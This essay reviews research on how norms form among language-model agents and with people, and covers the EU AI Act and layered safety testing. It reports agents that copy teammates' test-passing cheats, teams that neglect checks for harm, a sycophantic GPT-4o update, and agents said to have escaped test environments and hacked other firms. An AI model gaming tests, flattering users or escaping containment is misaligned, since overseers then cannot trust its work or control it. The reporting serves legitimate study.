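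Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier code. A program marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more readily than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

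A teammate's cheat could spread because it shows that the team tolerates cheating, or because it shows how to pass an otherwise impossible test. When Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. But copying remained common, and in another experiment 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. Agents therefore seem to have learned both that cheating was tolerated and how to do it.

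Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

Vaid says the accepted cheat supplied a group norm. By Anagnou and Salge's definition, it is closer to contagion, because the cheats spread even where no agent rewarded cheating or punished honesty. The warnings came closest to a sanction, but they supported the official rule. They also worked best early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that the record had left unlabelled, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. The habit did not outlast the task in the networks either, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

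Working in a team can also make agents less careful even when no agent sets a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

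A single agent usually put safety first. Programs built by a team of one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model, caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and 36 points for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team of its copies would do on another.

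Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they noticed. Across the five models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. With the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

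The researchers then made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and had the manager write a safety document for everyone. With these changes, teams did about as well as single agents on both tasks with most models. This is better evidence for the explanation than the statistical analysis is, because the researchers changed who was responsible and the outcome changed.

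The programmers tended to leave each other's work alone, probably because of how the manager divided the work and because the models were trained to follow instructions closely. This is a difference between a team and a single agent, but it doesn't appear to be a norm, since the programmers couldn't message each other and no one rebuked them for going beyond their part of the job.

### Memory, rewards and shared tasks

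These settings differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Setting | What agents saw of each other | How others could respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | Partners' recent choices | By raising or lowering their points | A shared name |
| Moltbook | Posts, comments and votes | With comments and votes | Little adaptation |
| Networks of programmers | Six neighbours' code | With warnings, in some networks | Cheating spread |
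| Sepsis team | Files in a shared folder | Mostly through the manager's instructions | Less checking for harm |

Memory is necessary in the naming game, since Saab and Abdallah's groups never agreed without it, but it isn't sufficient for consensus. Li and colleagues list Moltbook's agents as having their own memories, and attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared one. Vaid's teams had a shared record, and so, in effect, did each neighbourhood in the networks.

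A habit can spread without rewards from other agents, as cheating did in Vaid's networks. Reactions from other agents can also have little effect. Moltbook's agents could vote on each other's posts, but the votes hardly changed what the agents wrote.

The most plausible explanation for the contrast is the shared task. In the naming game, an agent scores only by matching its partner, and in the programming networks, a neighbour's code shows how to pass a test that honest work fails. Paying attention to others helps the agent in both cases, even though copying a cheat breaks the programmers' instructions. By contrast, an agent on Moltbook can publish a post about beekeeping while ignoring the previous post. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by giving some agents on a network like Moltbook a joint task, while leaving their memories and the voting system unchanged.

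Agreement also depends on which agents meet. In Saab and Abdallah's experiments with mixed groups of four models, 21 of 189 runs ended in agreement when agents could talk only to others with similar preferences, compared with 78 when the same number of conversations took place between random partners. Part of the improvement came from spreading conversations more evenly, because the first arrangement had left some agents without a partner for long periods. A network divided into forums by topic might keep groups apart in a similar way.

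### Whether the experimenters built the norm in

In the naming game, the researchers awarded points for matching names. Anagnou and Salge object that this choice also decided the outcome, since the theory of such games had long predicted that agents with these rewards would reach a convention. They accept that the experiment shows models can sustain a norm when somebody gives them an incentive, but it doesn't show which norms they would form on their own.

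Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise the further problem that descriptions of the naming game probably appear in the models' training data, since it is a classic experiment. A model that recognised the game could reproduce the known result, and an observer couldn't tell this from a convention that had really emerged. In a reply, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) accept that training data can contaminate some experiments, but deny that this rules out studying genuinely emergent behaviour.

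Both objections apply more strongly to the finding that groups agree than to the findings about what they agree on. The rewards treat all names alike, so they can't explain why "her" wins among Qwen agents and "his" among Llama agents. Published accounts of the game don't predict this difference either. As Flint and colleagues point out, the standard model can strengthen a preference that agents already have, but it can't create or reverse one. Those effects must come from how each language model responds to its memories, and the experimenters didn't design those responses.

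Results from other games support the same reply. Anagnou and Salge describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of 12 agents repeatedly decided how much to give each other. The more successful half survived each game, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. The payoffs were the same for every model, but over ten generations generosity rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. When the agents could spend resources to punish each other, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. The payoffs explain why giving and punishing mattered, but not why the models handled them so differently.

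Vaid's experiments avoid part of the problem, because the agents received no points. The instructions also prohibited cheating, so the experimenter had not asked for the behaviour that spread. But a single sentence about how the system accepted code was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat when they worked alone and had no teammate to copy. An ordinary description of the workplace can therefore give agents an incentive to cheat.

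Outside the laboratory, agents' goals are often vague. Anagnou and Salge imagine an agent that buys supplies for a company. Its instructions are to get a good deal, its training inclines it to be helpful to the seller's agent, and neither aim has a numerical value. They recommend running the same situation with and without explicit payoffs, and comparing base models with fine-tuned ones, to find out what such agents treat as important. They also suggest replaying the logs of deployed systems with the agents' influence on each other removed, which would apply their second test to a real group.

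They add that researchers should measure what the agents do, not what they say. A buying agent might respond to a complaint by apologising for driving too hard a bargain, then bargain just as hard with the next supplier.

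## Whether systems in use learn the norms of the people around them

The agents in those experiments mostly formed groups with one another, whereas a deployed system usually joins people who already have norms. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care home, where a newcomer has to learn unwritten rules about when it is acceptable to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks.

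A home robot could learn these customs in two ways. It could infer them while in use, without any change to its weights, from what people do and how they react. Or its developer could collect people's reactions and retrain the model on them, so that a later version behaves differently.

### Normative competence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield uses the term normative competence for the ability to work out a community's norms from its members' behaviour and sanctions, and to act on those norms. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell write that this requires an agent to notice a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust what it does next. This can be hard even in simple cases. If a supplier stops answering an AI agent that buys goods for a shop, the supplier may be punishing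 the shop for paying late, or may be on holiday.

The essay argues that developers can't solve the problem by loading the right norms into a model beforehand, because instructions never cover every situation and norms have gaps and change over time. Suppose a local official urges the shop to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. An agent could know every relevant law and still not know how the community would react if the shop dropped the supplier.

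An agent is competent if it anticipates and avoids sanctions, but it is compliant only if it keeps to the rules even when nobody would punish a breach. A shoplifter who knows exactly what the cameras cover, for example, is competent but not compliant.

The essay also defines degrees of competence. An agent is ε-competent if, across a range of communities, it scores at most ε below an agent that already knows the norms. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it, ε can't be zero. For example, if each community has one such rule and the penalty for breaking it is 20 points, even the best learner will end up 20 points behind. An agent that can learn by watching other people's mistakes avoids this penalty.

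### Silly rules

A fair test of whether a model learns the norms of the people around it has to use norms it couldn't have learned in training. A model that follows the rule of waiting for the host before eating, for example, may have learned it from text about table manners. Researchers therefore use what *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls silly rules. A rule is important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with many dress codes. People may still take silly rules very seriously.

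Their example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although they shoot most of their game with shotguns. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. A robot that copied only the steps that help an arrow fly would also break these norms.

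Silly rules can help a group by showing whether its members still enforce rules at all. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, belonging to a group pays off only if enough members punish breaches of the important rules. A member who has counted α punishers and β non-punishers estimates the chance that the next person will punish as

*p* = α / (α + β)

Suppose a member starts with a count of one punisher and one non-punisher, which gives an estimate of 1/2 for the share of punishers. If all rules are important, seeing one punisher raises the estimate to 2/3. If nine rules in ten are silly, the member sees ten interactions in the time it takes to see one that involves an important rule, and seeing ten punishers in a row raises the estimate to 11/12.

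In simulations, groups with many silly rules that were easy to uphold coped better when members wrongly believed that few others would punish violations, and broke up faster when enforcement had collapsed. Groups with many silly rules failed when the rules were hard to uphold. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

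### A newcomer in a café

Li and colleagues built a small world with 50 hidden norms. Six to ten agents move around a café grid, and the newcomer has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. The other agents follow scripts, and all but one of them obey the norm in force. The norm might be that everyone must leave by the left door, that agents may move only on even-numbered turns, that the queue bends one step to the left, or that agents in orange shirts must sit in the top left corner. An agent can make a forbidden move, but a red X then marks it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each breach and gains 10 for each goal.

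The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it chooses a move and records its current belief about the norm. It then takes its final belief, which it can no longer revise, into three new episodes in the café and three in a different layout, such as a library. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't succeed by ignoring the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without ever breaking the norm.

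| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance, 25 of the norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open models scored 4% or less. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals in the café, so most of its failures came from breaking the norm. The most informative comparison is between the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which obeyed a norm about twice as often when it knew what the norm was. The human result shows only that people can solve the task. Fifty people tried two norms each, so about four attempted each norm. Li and colleagues counted only the best performance, so an average person might do considerably worse.

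At step 40 of one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents must not move within a distance of six from an agent in another group, which they could recognise by shirt colour. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and none of these moves was punished with a red X. Even one unpunished move is evidence against a ban, but the model kept its belief until step 96, when it received a sanction for a move of its own.

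The models' beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the models kept breaking norms after that. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. People may even learn how to punish by watching others, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*.

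The design of the test may explain part of the models' weakness. According to the appendix, the text prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions, but other agents' sanctions appeared as marks in the picture. Models might have learned more from others' mistakes if the prompt had described those sanctions too. That would not obviously help with the 173 unpunished moves, which produced no marks.

Models also invented rules. In Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules had no basis in the norm or the task instructions. For example, Opus 5 correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but also invented a required exit route and areas to stay out of.

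Training on similar norms helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% with the best of four training tasks, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

### Silence as a sanction

In everyday life, people who break a norm often aren't told what they did wrong. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used a sanction similar to being ignored. A small language model joined two others to discuss difficult exam questions, with three rounds per question. The other two enforced one of 48 norms, such as including a light bulb emoji or ending every message with the made-up word "klomble". If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the newcomer received the others' reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, it received only "No response."

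The newcomer mostly watched at first and gradually took a larger part over 50 questions. A record of its last ten discussions wasn't enough for it to learn the norms, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%.

Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a second model that edited the newcomer's drafts to fit the norm. They tried four designs. One rewrote each draft to resemble the other agents' past messages. Another put the norm into words and then applied it. Of the remaining two, one also compared accepted messages with ignored ones, and the other also kept track of what each agent seemed to believe.

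The design that only rewrote drafts followed the norm most often, 61% of the time on average. The design that first put the norm into words followed it 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Some failures had little to do with understanding the norm. With Qwen, the rewriting module followed a norm of starting with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but only 2% when the word was "zorbax". Norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times, such as "true" exactly twice, were also hard to follow, probably because the module had to count the word across the whole message.

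In a further experiment, individual members of the group had habits that nobody enforced. In one discussion, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module that tracked beliefs inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". It could have detected its mistake by leaving out the star once and checking whether the others still replied. In general, the modules that followed the norm best also copied irrelevant habits the most. Modules that took sanctions into account copied them somewhat less.

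Copying everything can be sensible when it takes little effort, since an unnecessary star is harmless and exclusion is not. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying harder by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Accuracy and norm following dropped steeply with nearly all modules, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model.

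Children also copy unnecessary actions, which psychologists call over-imitation. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may tap it too. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children do this because they take such actions to be norms, and that they copy fewer of them when copying has a downside for them. Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models also tend to copy but are not selective in the way children are.

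That conclusion is plausible, but no children took part in these discussions, and the child studies used different tasks. The rewriting module was also instructed to match the patterns in earlier messages, so some of its copying came from following that instruction. The other modules were instructed to find the norm but still copied irrelevant habits.

Li and colleagues found less confusion in a similar test. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still followed six of the eight norms perfectly. For one of the other two, which banned an exit door, it treated the pauses as a rule about queueing and right of way. This test was easier because the model had already learned those norms and breaches were visibly marked.

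Copying behaviour and learning norms are therefore separate skills. Models can pick up behaviour from those around them, as Vaid's programming agents did when they readily copied their teammates' cheats, but they are much worse at telling which behaviour a group enforces.

### Retraining on ratings and hearts

A model can be retrained on users' reactions without understanding any of this while it is in use. The best-known case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

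Before release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the users' reactions. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

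OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the shift worse. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. But the update also changed how the model used its memory of users and newer data, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

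In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran such a comparison with a different reaction, the heart emoji that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a scorer on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this score had alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

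| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Replies containing "bye" | Drop in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | about 110 | 2.0% | 4% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | 2.8% | 16% |

The retrained models wrote more cheerfully, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart because people often add one when they end a conversation. The scorer learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the model learned to say goodbye.

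This experiment shows that users' reactions can change a model's manners, but the behaviour it learned was hardly a norm among the users. Nobody had shown that they expected a chatbot to say goodbye early or would disapprove if it didn't. A person who adds a heart is also reacting to one reply, not expressing a group's view. The scorer even penalised some justified refusals, because people rarely reward a reply that refuses their request.

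Retraining on pooled reactions also can't fit a model to one community. Suppose a tenth of users add hearts to replies with exclamation marks, while everyone else finds the marks tiresome but never reacts. Retraining will put more exclamation marks in everyone's replies. A care home whose residents prefer a calm tone would get the same model as a teenagers' gaming group. To avoid this, the developer would have to train separate versions or give the model information about its audience.

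Faster retraining doesn't solve that problem. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that the company retrains on billions of tokens of user interactions, producing a new version about every five hours. This makes the model more like the systems in the theory of performative prediction, where each version influences the data for the next. But each update combines the reactions of many users, who may work in offices with different customs.

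### Who does the adapting

On this evidence, current models are better at following norms they already know than at learning new ones by taking part in a setting. GPT-5.6 Sol could follow most of the café's norms once it knew them, but it learned fewer than half by taking part, and the agents on Moltbook hardly adapted to one another either. Retraining does change models, but it is slow compared with a conversation, and it shifts them towards whatever gets reactions across all users. This counts against treating a language model as a social partner that learns and sets norms with the people around it, as Grosman and Reigeluth treat recommenders.

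A model's failure to adapt counts less against the broader view that norms arise in the whole activity, because the people around the model can still adapt. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff noticed the problem, rewrote the instructions and brought back the old version. On a smaller scale, a care home manager can add a line about the television to the robot's instructions. The other participants may also adapt in ways nobody planned. In NormGym, weaker newcomers made the rest of the community take longer routes and earn lower rewards. People who had to work around a clumsy robot every day might eventually change their customs to suit it.

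Defenders of the situated view can also object that the test worlds are artificial. The café's agents never explain themselves, answer a question or make allowances for a newcomer, all of which people do. Most real norms also resemble something in the training data, so a model may only need to recognise which familiar norm applies. These are good reasons to expect better results in real workplaces, but such workplaces are harder in other ways. Li and colleagues point out that the norms in their tests never change and that every breach brings an immediate, public sanction. In real workplaces, people often respond to a breach by gossiping or avoiding the offender, and a robot may never find out.

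The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes institutional bodies, chosen by democratic procedures, that would write down a community's standards and answer agents' questions as they arise. A retailers' association, for example, could commit its members' agents to resisting political pressure when choosing suppliers, and could refer unclear cases to a jury. GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it knew the norm, which suggests that such advice could work well.

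Another option is to give models general principles and let them use judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses Anthropic's constitution, a document of principles for its Claude models. The constitution contrasts rigid rules with judgement that can adapt to new situations. According to the paper, judgement is in principle more robust when norms change. But a model can take a local norm into account only if it has noticed the norm or been told about it.

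Better learning would also bring risks. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that people often follow norms they don't endorse, or accept norms that work against their own needs. If the care home's staff habitually talked over the residents, a normatively competent robot might learn to do the same. A manager who writes down the norms could leave that one out, but can include only the norms that come to mind, and may not think of the snack queue until after the robot has cut in line.

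## What to test and who is responsible: the model, the product or the institution

If a care home's robot cuts in line for snacks, the residents could complain to the company that trained its model, the company that sells the robot, or the manager who put the robot to work. Someone who thinks norms are in the model would test the model before release and expect its developer to fix any problems. Someone who thinks norms arise in the activity the robot takes part in would test the robot among residents and staff. Someone who thinks technical and social causes are inseparable would examine the whole care home, including its staffing, its rules and how it handles complaints.

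Hiring is a better example for comparing these practices because the law covers it in more detail. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second company (the vendor) uses it to build an assistant that ranks job applications, and a public hospital uses the assistant to recruit nurses. A test of the model could compare its ratings of identical applications under different names. This test would be cheap and cover every product built on the model, but a model's measured values shift with the task, so the result might not hold for ranking nurses. A test of the product would include the vendor's instructions and the hospital's criteria. An examination of the hospital would also cover what recruiters do with the ranking.

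*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) discusses an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Measures of fairness conflict, so the agency can choose one sensibly only if it knows who is most at risk from an unfair decision. Even then, the outcome depends on features of the institution that a test of the software would not cover: whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to somebody independent.

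### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* sets out the duties of the companies that provide models and systems, and of "deployers", the organisations that use the systems.

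| Role | In the example | Main duties | Applies to this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow copyright law, summarise the training content; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks | Now |
| System provider | The vendor | Show before sale that the product meets requirements on data, accuracy, risk and human oversight; correct problems later | From December 2027 |
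| Deployer | The hospital | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, put a capable person in charge of oversight, inform applicants, assess effects on fundamental rights | From December 2027 |

The duties in the last two rows apply because the Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. That classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so the duties would not apply if the same model were used in a product that writes birthday invitations. The hospital must assess effects on rights because it is a public body. The Commission explains that only someone who knows the context of use can fully identify certain risks to rights, which is similar to the claim about norms in situated accounts.

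These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards for them were late. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for systems used in employment. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act's main duties in the hiring example fall on the company that trained the model, although some bans and transparency rules already apply to products, including the rule that a chatbot must tell people it is a chatbot.

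The European Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that evaluators may ask for the model's weights and source code, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. They could therefore study its internal activity as well as its answers. They may also require the provider to switch off logging of their activity, which should make it harder for a developer to train a model for the test. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

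Enforcement is more divided for products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office enforces the bans and transparency rules when one company provides both the model and the system, or when the system is built into a very large platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other systems. The hiring assistant would therefore have one supervisor for its model and another for the product.

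The first big dispute is about when the Act begins to apply. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Both companies have said the agents escaped from test environments, and the Act exempts research and development before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal proceedings could open in December.

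### A norm that appears only in use

Suppose the hospital's recruiters begin to question any colleague who interviews a low-ranked applicant. The colleague has to justify the choice in front of the others, and after a few months hardly anyone departs from the ranking. Following it has become a norm, with this public questioning as the sanction. Nobody trained the model to make recruiters follow its ranking, and the vendor's manual may even tell them to use their own judgement.

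The legal categories don't fit this case well. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between model and system is often unclear. The Act's definition of a system follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD says it deliberately left liability out of its definition. Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, and a system as the model plus an interface, the configuration and any other components, such as a database that the model can search.

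By that test, a norm can change category without any visible change in behaviour. A preference for applicants with hospital experience belongs to the system if it comes from the vendor's standing instructions to the assistant, but to the model if the vendor fine-tunes the model to have it. A Chinese court had to decide such a question when it convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of the app had drawn out the behaviour.

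The recruiters' norm of deferring to the ranking is in neither the model nor the rest of the software. Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital would be the obvious party to deal with this norm, since it must monitor the assistant and give somebody real power to oversee it. The vendor would also remain responsible for the product's compliance throughout its life. But these duties concern risks and incidents, and the recruiters' deference may not look like either. The vendor must repeat its assessment if the system or its purpose changes substantially, but here only the recruiters' behaviour has changed. The norm might well go unnoticed unless the hospital counted how often its staff overruled the assistant.

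Responsibility for norms that form among agents is even harder to assign. The European Commission's service desk for the Act says that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules apply to it. Those rules cover each agent separately. But if AI purchasing agents from five companies settled on a convention of ignoring small suppliers, much as agents in the naming game settled on a letter, no company would be the provider of the group. The duty to reduce large-scale risks might cover a convention that threatened many people's rights, but probably not this one.

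### Whether a model can be safe on its own

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety can never be secured in a model alone. The brief responds to the *International AI Safety Report* and draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer in the study of accidents in systems that rely on software. On this account, safety depends on how the model, operators, work instructions, organisations and other parts of a system behave together in their surroundings. Testing a model can show that it is reliable, but a system that uses a reliable model can still be unsafe.

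Reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate face recognition system can help a malicious government persecute a minority, while flying is safe even though weather models are sometimes wrong, because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe therefore wants designers to begin with what must not happen in a particular setting and then work out what that requires of each part of the system. Developers usually start instead with a finished model and add filters or further training. Because a general-purpose model has no particular setting, Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler systems would be better for many safety-critical settings.

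The argument is convincing about passed tests, since good results for the model can't establish that the hospital hires fairly. It is less convincing about failed tests. If a model rates identical applications differently when the name changes, the vendor has good reason to reject it whatever the hospital's procedures are. Some abilities, such as giving detailed help with a biological weapon, are also dangerous in almost any setting. And if a developer publishes the weights of such a model, nobody can redesign all the organisations that might use it.

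In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a 2024 brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf share Dobbe's starting point but still see a role for laboratory tests. They accept that a system is sociotechnical even in a laboratory, but they think the distinction between questions asked before and after deployment matters for policy. Before deployment, engineers can ask whether the code works and is reliable under laboratory conditions. Once people use a system, somebody also has to ask how it fits into their work.

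They illustrate this with SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital that uses machine learning to help staff recognise sepsis. The designers had modelled the diagnostic authority of physicians but hadn't considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its output. The program disrupted routines and broke unspoken rules, and it was effective partly because staff found ways to repair the damage. Testing its predictions could not have revealed this. Still, the designers had made their assumptions about who would use the program before deployment, and they might have corrected them by talking to nurses. The line is useful for deciding when to ask a question, as long as developers don't treat it as the end of their responsibility.

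### Three layers of testing for a hiring assistant

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed combining such questions in a framework with three layers: what a system can do and tends to do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society and institutions once many people use it. The hiring assistant example shows why a good result in one layer may not carry over to the next. All the numbers in the example are invented.

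To test the capability layer, the vendor gives the assistant 200 equally strong applications, half under names common among the majority and half under names common in a minority. The assistant recommends 30 from each group, so the vendor finds no gap. The vendor would also check whether the assistant invents qualifications or penalises a career break.

For the human interaction layer, the hospital looks at what recruiters do with those recommendations. They interview 27 of the 30 recommended majority applicants but only 18 of the 30 from the minority. To judge the assistant's effect, the hospital needs to know how many of these applicants the same recruiters would have interviewed without it. If they would have interviewed 27 and 12, the product has narrowed an existing gap. If they would have interviewed 27 and 25, something about the way it presents applicants may have widened the gap.

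Suppose ten hospitals each shortlist 30% of well-qualified applicants. If they judge independently, someone who applies to all ten has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of being rejected everywhere. If all ten follow the same assistant and it always reaches the same verdict on the same person, that chance is 70%. Each hospital still shortlists 30% of these applicants, so no hospital would see anything unusual in its own records. The vendor could detect the problem by comparing verdicts across its customers. Evaluators would also want to know whether nursing schools had begun teaching students to write for the assistant, because that could mean a new norm for applications was forming.

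Current practice covers these layers unevenly. The AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models now, but the hospital's duties to monitor the assistant and assess its effects on rights do not apply for another year. Dobbe points out that the *International AI Safety Report* also deals mainly with technical ways to reduce risk. User testing can also mislead if it measures only whether users are pleased. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because a small group of users had seemed to like it.

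### Writing norms down

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Auditors can test models against these documents. Publishing them also partly addresses Klenk's objection that nobody can observe a designer's intention, since a published document is at least evidence of one. A written rule isn't yet a social norm, but it could become one if customers and competitors came to treat breaking it as disgraceful.

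Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, criticise such documents for stating values in plain text without any structure for reasoning about them. Suppose a student asks a model that has been instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. The instruction doesn't determine which is helpful. The paper contrasts this with law, which has procedures for interpretation, precedents, and obligations attached to roles. The criticism is fair when a document states only a bare principle. A developer could meet part of it by publishing its decisions on hard cases and the reasons for them, so that later decisions had something like precedents to follow.

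Edelman and colleagues argue more broadly that aligning a model with the organisation that operates it isn't enough if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, which a recommender system records as engagement, its company reports as daily active users, and the market values as quarterly revenue. Similarly, the hospital wants good nurses, but the vendor may sell the hiring assistant on the hours it saves, and recruiters may then be judged on how quickly they fill posts. The researchers want to align AI systems and institutions together, using what they call thick models of value, which record why people hold a value and how it relates to others.

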